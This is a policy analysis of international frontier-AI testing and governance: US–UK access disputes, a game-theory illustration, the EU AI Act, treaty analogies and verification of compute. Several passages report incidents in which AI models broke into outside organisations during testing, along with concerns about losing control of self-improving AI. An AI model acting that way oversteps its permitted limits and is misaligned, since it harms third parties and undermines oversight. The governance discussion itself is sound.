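The American official's description of the policy is hard to reconcile with earlier events. British testers had worked on Fable 5 before its launch in June, and had tested Astra only about three weeks before the Politico report. American reviewers may have gone first both times and finished early enough for Britain to test too. If so, the policy was already in place, but it did not start keeping Britain from testing before release until September.

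The security argument has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to defenders only until attackers get something similar, and each organisation with access is another place it could leak from. The UK institute had also had an accident with Mythos 5 in July. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so they need warning of these flaws just as urgently. A British tester might also find a weakness that American reviewers had missed, which would help protect American systems too.

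On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

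Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports and does not show how long the restriction lasted. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was longer, at 40 days from launch to the reported reversal.

### What is confirmed

The public record is much firmer for June than for September and October.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The United States barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Anthropic's public statements, and a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent the letter |
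| The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | The Financial Times report, Anthropic's announcement that only US organisations had the model, and the institute director's acknowledgement |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make Britain wait | One unnamed person familiar with the matter and one unnamed senior US official, then an unnamed British official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | An inference, since Anthropic has not given its reason |
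| Britain also missed other models launched in September | No confirmation |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph's report, which other outlets repeated |

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) includes Reuters' description of Politico's two sources. The British confirmation makes the story much more credible because it came from the other side of the dispute. But the coverage does not date the request, which may have come before or after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

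On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links these models to the request, but neither company has confirmed withholding them from Britain. The reversal is the least certain part of the story, because the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it.

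### Why states might rush: an illustration

Cooperation can fail even when every government would prefer well-tested models, as a simple game shows. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to test their frontier models thoroughly or rush them out. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for the state that receives it.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
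| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. A is one point better off rushing in both cases, and so is B. So both rush and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. A promise to test does not help, because each state still gains by breaking it.

Now suppose that a state caught rushing pays a penalty of 3, and that this happens with probability *p*. If the other state tests, rushing is worth 4 − 3*p* on average. Testing is better when:

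3 > 4 − 3*p*, so *p* > 1/3

The threshold is the same if the other state rushes, because 1 > 2 − 3*p* also gives *p* > 1/3. Inspectors would therefore need to catch just over a third of violations. A smaller penalty requires better inspection. With a penalty of 1.5, inspectors would have to catch more than two thirds, and with a penalty of 1 or less, even perfect inspection would not make testing the better choice.

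States that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish each other. If each tests until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round, the first to rush gains one point immediately and loses one point in each round afterwards. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, those losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the gain when *d* is more than one half. Developers release new models often, so there would be many rounds. But the threat of punishment works only if each state can see what the other is doing and neither believes that a single early win would decide the race.

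The result also depends on how much a state gains by rushing alone. A poorly tested model might cause a disaster that hurts both states, so the lone rusher gets only 2 instead of 4. Each state then does best by copying the other. If the other tests, it gets 3 by testing and 2 by rushing. If the other rushes, it gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. Mutual testing is stable without any penalty, but mutual rushing is stable too.

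Which of the two happens depends on trust. If A thinks B will test with probability *q*, testing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Rushing is worth 2 whatever B does. A should therefore test if it thinks B is more likely than not to test. Voluntary cooperation can make a difference because joint tests and regular contact between officials give each state reasons to expect restraint from the other. Scientific evidence also matters, because a government that doubts the danger will think it can win by rushing alone.

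### Where the game does not fit

In the game, states make the choices, but companies train and release the models. A government may want thorough testing while its developers race each other, and a company may want to share a model that its government wants to keep at home. Each company also has to consider how governments will treat it. By September, Washington's orders had already kept Anthropic from offering its best products for 18 days, whereas the UK institute had no legal power to punish it for withholding a model. Whatever Anthropic's actual reason was, most of the pressure on it came from Washington.

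The game penalizes states that rush. The June controls resembled such a penalty, since the administration accused Anthropic of recklessness. But in September the threat of such controls could discourage a developer from letting a second government test its model, which would reduce testing.

Unlike the players in the game, Britain and the United States are also not in the same position. Britain has few frontier models of its own to rush, so it can't respond to a loss of access by withholding something equally valuable. It has some influence, because evaluators in the United States use the UK institute's Inspect software and American officials may want to draw on the skills of the institute's staff. But Inspect is open source, so Britain could hardly withdraw it.

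The biggest difference is that access to a model is valuable in itself. In the first version of the game, a state that tests instead of rushing gives up a point, and only the other state gains. In September both governments wanted to test but disagreed about who should go first. The first government to get a new model can repair its networks sooner, and its intelligence agencies may learn how to use the model against others. So a government could be serious about testing and still exclude its allies.

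### The case for voluntary arrangements

The most obvious advantage of voluntary cooperation is speed. American agencies took about two months to produce their framework and finished almost on schedule. A compulsory scheme would probably have needed an act of Congress, and several new generations of models could have come out before it passed.

Voluntary schemes are also easier to correct. If 30 days proves too short, the administration can negotiate a longer period with developers. It can also extend the scheme to biological risks without asking other countries to amend a treaty. This flexibility is useful while nobody knows how long a good review takes or which tests predict real harm. Britain benefited from it in October, when the White House could apparently restore access without anyone else's approval.

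The UK institute's experience suggests that developers may also be more candid when they do not fear a fine. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face probing questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what they learned from attacking their own safeguards. However, collecting these details makes a government a more attractive target for hackers.

The last advantage of a voluntary scheme is that it can exist where a compulsory one would fail. Even though the scheme was voluntary, the White House delayed signing the order because of its effect on competitiveness, and cut the review period by two thirds, so it would hardly have accepted a licensing system. A weak scheme can still build the staff and methods that a stronger one would need.

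### The case against them

The main weakness is the lack of verification. In the game, *p* is close to zero when outsiders cannot check what the parties do. Because the American framework is unpublished, the public cannot tell whether a developer gave officials a model for 30 days or three, or whether the officials examined it carefully. Companies have kept the promises they made in Seoul unevenly, which is a reason not to assume the best.

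It is also too easy for a company to stop sharing models, which it can do without notice or explanation. Britain learned in September that a third party can also cause an institute to lose access. The same flexibility that made access easy to remove helped restore it, but it makes planning difficult because institute staff need to know months ahead whether they will have a model to test.

Voluntary arrangements may also hide pressure on companies. When a regulator orders a company to withdraw a product, the company can usually see the rule and challenge the decision in court. If the White House makes a request instead, the company may comply because it fears something worse, and it has no formal decision to challenge. The order also includes a standard clause saying that it creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept its model for 60 days. The arrangement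 can therefore be too weak to reassure the public and still leave companies with little protection.

The most serious problem for other governments is their dependence on the country where a developer is based. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so the US government can restrict foreign access whenever it sees a security reason, whatever those companies have agreed with the British government. A British law requiring access would help against an unwilling company, but it would not override US restrictions. It might even force a developer to break one country's law to obey the other's.

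The two governments still have a strong common interest in finding dangerous flaws, and the October reversal suggests that this interest has some influence on what they do. Voluntary cooperation is good enough for joint research and developing tests, where losing a few weeks does little harm. It is much less suitable as Britain's only source of warning about a new model, because Britain may lose access just when a model is unusually dangerous and the US government most wants to keep it to itself.

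## What would stronger international arrangements look like?

The EU has the strongest binding rules on frontier AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine any developer that offers its models in Europe, and by December it was preparing its first cases. Elsewhere, leaders proposed common testing, shared incident reports and a new international body in the autumn of 2026, but none of these proposals is binding yet.

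### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to "providers", which for frontier models usually means developers. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how they trained and tested it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. A developer whose model crosses the Act's compute threshold must also notify the Commission within two weeks. The Act then treats the model as posing "systemic risk", and the developer must:

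- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attacks on its safeguards, and keep records.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including those that come from developing the model.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on from hackers and thieves.

Unlike a drug company with a new medicine, the developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Act also doesn't specify any capability that would make a model unacceptable, so developers still set their own thresholds.

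The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific ones. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign it give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They must normally bring in independent evaluators, but are exempt if they search and find nobody qualified. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death.

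Meta refused to sign. The law still applies to it, but the company has to find its own way of showing that it complies.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but the EU has been more willing to delay other parts of the Act. Tanner and colleagues note that it postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, by 16 months.

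### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

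The Commission first used these powers after the summer's accidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations. In October its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. The office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

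By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal cases could open that month, but Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the decision may slip into January in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission could lose, since lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the accidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these accidents happened during tests. The Commission can reply that the Act explicitly makes developers responsible for systemic risks that stem from development. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that customers were already using.

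The UK institute has warned that risks now emerge during development, so a law that applies only from release would miss some of the most important ones. If the two companies win this dispute, the EU will probably have to amend the Act to cover those risks.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but the treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members.

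Governments that ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban or pause particular uses. These duties could help someone whom a welfare algorithm has treated unfairly.

The treaty would do much less about a dangerous frontier model. Governments can choose whether to apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with them by other means. They can exempt activities that protect national security, and the treaty excludes national defence altogether. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. It sets no thresholds and has no inspectors, and its members report to each other at a conference.

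### Does American incident reporting have legal force?

President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers "must" report security incidents, but a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing it. The duty would have to come from an act of Congress, a regulation based on one, or a contract with the developer. The Reuters account in The Straits Times mentions none of these, nor any penalty. Unless the administration identifies a legal basis, the demand is best seen as political pressure. That pressure can still be effective, since developers remember what happened to Anthropic in June.

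Some American states do have binding rules. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. But loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so July's break-ins would probably not have qualified under that heading.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which specialists worried that different definitions would make incidents hard to compare across borders. California and New York have coordinated their definitions. A similar agreement between the United States and the EU would be more useful, because the same few companies would be reporting to both.

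### The call led by Norway and Finland

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By mid-October more than 30 countries had joined, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

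*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the call's first signatories. The signatories therefore had jurisdiction over very little frontier development. Not all the absent countries were opposed, since Britain, France and Japan signed a similar text in November.

The leaders want "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. But they address this request to companies, not legislators, and do not say who would make the testing mandatory. A company that requires its own staff to test a model could claim to have complied.

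More ambitiously, they ask UN members to explore creating a body that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Governments would first have to agree on the thresholds, which they have been trying to do since the Seoul summit.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and he has asked the UK institute to draft standards for it. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that the British government wants to bring international standards to the G20 in 2027.

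The G20 is an attractive place to seek a stronger agreement because the United States, China, India and the EU all belong to it. But it works by consensus, so any member can block a text, and it has no permanent staff to check what members do afterwards. Britain is more likely to get agreement on how to test a model than on when to stop one.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and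 government and 11 AI leaders.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. China and the United States did not sign either, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

In the most useful new promise, developers undertake to have ways of shutting a model down, including while it is being trained or used inside the company. Signatories also plan to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All three measures go further than the Seoul commitments.

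Other passages are weaker than they first appear. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the commitment has no effect in a country without such standards. Developers' support for independent evaluation is qualified twice in one sentence, by "where appropriate" and "as appropriate". The signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

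Even the word "verification" was a late addition. It is missing from the Canadian version but is listed as a priority in the Dutch one and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). None of the commitments specifies who would verify what. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement. The declaration also contains no shared limits on risk.

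Macron has suggested making acceptance of the principles a condition of market access. That would give companies a much stronger reason to keep their promises, but governments would have to write this requirement into law in more precise language.

### The UN dialogue and Guterres's request

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum open to all 193 member states. António Guterres, the secretary-general, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI. The dialogue gives those countries a say but has no power to make rules. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has so far not called for any meetings after that.

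On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a more substantial arrangement, an "AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that cannot afford them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants it ready within a year. He also wants countries to share information about near misses, so that they can learn from incidents in which no one was hurt.

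Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. A year is enough time to agree on a general text, but probably not on a treaty with inspectors.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She wants this to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados is a small market, so it would have more leverage if it negotiated together with its neighbours. Cutting off a model would stop its use inside the country, but would not stop an attack from abroad.

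| Arrangement | What it requires or proposes | Of whom | By when | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Developers offering models in the EU | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Information requests, evaluations, fines |
| Norwegian and Finnish call | Testing before release, common standards, a possible international body | Companies, governments and UN members | No date | Independent evaluators; the new body might enable verification |
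| British G20 plan | International standards and a global agreement | G20 members | During 2027 | Not settled |
| Paris Call | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | Governments and companies that sign | No date | National authorities and outside evaluators, where appropriate |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion | All UN members | Next session in May 2027 | None |
| Guterres's framework | Shared safety measures, testing and transparency | All UN members | Within a year | Independent oversight, not yet designed |

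### Could countries rely on each other's tests?

Mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's test results, would require the fewest new institutions and rules. A developer would hand over its model for testing once instead of several times, so the model could leak from fewer places. Countries without access to unreleased models would benefit most.

Aviation regulators already work roughly this way. The country where a manufacturer is based certifies a new aircraft, and others usually do a lighter review. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it depends on the first regulator being careful. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the American regulator had left much of the certification to Boeing's own employees. The European regulator then did its own review before it let the aircraft fly again.

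As in aviation, a few countries are home to most AI manufacturers, and governments are tempted to trust their national champions. But the comparison fails in other ways. A developer can change a model within weeks of a test, while an airline cannot quickly redesign a certified aircraft. The most important AI results may also be classified, whereas aviation regulators can inspect each other's paperwork.

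### Could inspectors treat chips like uranium?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks governments' declarations of their nuclear material. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency uses precise quantities, such as 8 kilograms for plutonium, which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. If material is missing, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

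Advanced AI chips resemble enriched uranium in some ways. Few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

But AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors use as a benchmark, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Copying a model would also be harder to detect than removing plutonium, because the original stays in place. And inspectors can weigh uranium without learning how to build a bomb, while anyone who reads a developer's training code learns secrets that competitors would pay for.

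The politics would also be harder, because an AI agency would have to start with the two most powerful countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, placed most of the burden on countries without nuclear weapons and did not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same inspections.

Nuclear inspection also took decades to develop. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but Iraq hid a weapons programme from it until 1991, and governments negotiated broader rights of access only after that. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The body that Norway and Finland have in mind would be much weaker than the IAEA, at least at first, because it would "enable" verification but might not carry it out itself.

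### A general treaty first, limits later

Governments could instead begin with a treaty that commits them to very little, as they did to protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985 they promised to study the ozone layer and exchange information, but not to cut their use of any chemicals. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs.

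Several features of the Montreal Protocol would suit an agreement on AI. Members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds majority, and the change generally binds all members without new ratification. They restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. They also set up a fund to help poorer members comply. Guterres's framework could start with common tests and incident reports, and add limits as the evidence improves.

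Agreement on CFCs was easier, however, because governments could measure them by the tonne, few companies made them, and substitutes were being developed. No country expected to become more powerful by using more CFCs. Frontier AI also has few producers, but there is no agreed way to measure its danger and no harmless substitute for it, and governments expect it to make them more powerful.

Starting with a general treaty postpones the difficult negotiations, and countries may never reach agreement. On climate change, governments signed a general convention in 1992 and added binding targets for richer countries in the Kyoto Protocol five years later. The United States never ratified the protocol, and global emissions kept rising.

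Treaty-making is also slow compared with AI development. The ozone negotiations were unusually quick, yet almost four years passed between the signing of the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol's entry into force. That is about as long as OpenAI's ChatGPT had been available by December 2026.

### What verification could observe

Every one of these designs depends on finding out whether developers and states are keeping their word. Inspectors could look at four things.

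| Object | How to check it | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Sales records, registers of chips, site visits, electricity use | Who is able to train a large model | Smuggled chips, and what people use the chips for |
| Large training runs | Declarations, cloud companies' records, repeating part of the training | How much computation went into a model | Small but dangerous models, copied weights, later improvements |
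| Test records | Logs, and repeating a sample of the tests | Whether the developer tested and reported honestly | Abilities that the tests did not draw out |
| Incidents | Reports from developers, victims and whistleblowers | What has gone wrong in practice | Anything that nobody noticed or reported |

A rough calculation shows how visible a training run would be. A typical AI chip from 2023 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and training might use 40% of that. Ten thousand such chips would together do 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second. A run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, would take them:

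10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would use about 14 megawatts. A large factory can use that much, and a government could probably hide the run. A run a hundred times larger would occupy 100,000 chips for more than nine months and use about 140 megawatts, which is far harder to hide. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so detection gets harder every year.

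An inspector cannot tell from electricity use alone whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions. Repeating part of the training would help. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and the inspector would choose one stretch at random and run it again on trusted chips. If the result matched the next saved copy, the developer's record of the training would probably be genuine. The developer could still carry out a second run on undeclared chips, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of the hardware.

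The largest gap is activity that needs little computation. Someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, or connect an existing model to better tools, without doing anything that looks like a training run. Thieves who copy a model's weights don't need to train it at all.

Several weak checks can still add up to a useful one. Suppose that each of the four has only a 15% chance of exposing a violation. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

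1 − 0.85^4 ≈ 0.48

That would be enough to deter cheating in the illustrative game described earlier, where inspectors had to catch just over a third of violations. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because a state that hides its chips will also hide its test records. This makes whistleblowers valuable, since an engineer who worked on a secret training run knows about it however well the government has disguised the building.

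Much of this technology still needs work. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 staff from several leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Tools for checking an agreement take years to build, so it makes sense to start before anyone has agreed on limits.

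### One overseer or many?

Komaitis supports the testing and incident reporting in the Norwegian and Finnish call but doubts the need for a global body. He prefers how the internet is governed, where one organisation develops technical standards, others hand out addresses, and none is in charge of the whole network. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, governments, companies and universities set up their own emergency response teams. A forum founded in 1990 connected these teams so they could warn each other.

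One proposal is for evaluators in many countries to test AI using compatible methods. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a danger in a public service or a local language that a lab in California would miss. Countries would need common standards, safe ways to exchange sensitive findings, accreditation for evaluators and controlled access to models.

This is a good way to find problems and avoids giving one body a monopoly on expertise. It is also closer to existing arrangements, since the Network could grow into it. One specialist in Tanner and colleagues' discussion saw a similar role for the UN, as an orchestra conductor rather than a writer of new rules.

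The internet comparison is weaker on enforcement. Companies have a strong reason to follow internet standards because they cannot connect to everyone else without them, but an AI developer that ignores a safety standard faces no automatic penalty and may reach the market sooner. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is much more concentrated than the internet. This is a problem for his proposal, because fifty evaluators can do little if three companies refuse them access.

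Governments can combine different models. Even the IAEA relies on national authorities to keep the basic accounts of nuclear material, which it then checks. Local evaluators could do most AI testing, while a small international body accredited them, collected incident reports and called governments together in an emergency.

### Can anything work without the United States and China?

The most serious objection to all these plans is that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have signed neither the Norwegian and Finnish call nor the Paris Call. The specialists Tanner and colleagues heard from in July expected little from the UN unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models.

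The objection is right about limits on development. If every country except the United States and China agreed to stop at a certain capability, American and Chinese developers could carry on, and the other countries would have given up their own industries without removing the danger. Inspectors could not enter a data centre in either country without its government's consent.

That argument is less persuasive for rules about sales. The EU can require American companies to evaluate their models and report incidents because those companies want European customers. Companies would find it harder to leave a larger group of countries with the same rules. Some of those countries also control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan makes many of the materials and tools. The Netherlands and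 Japan both signed the Paris Call. Using their position to enforce safety rules would be risky because the United States and China could retaliate. The Dutch and Japanese governments have so far restricted chip equipment mainly in line with American policy.

Other countries can also prepare without permission from the United States or China. They can agree on what counts as an incident, train evaluators, protect whistleblowers and decide in advance who would switch off a dangerous system. If the two powers later reach an agreement, already having working definitions and trained evaluators would save years.
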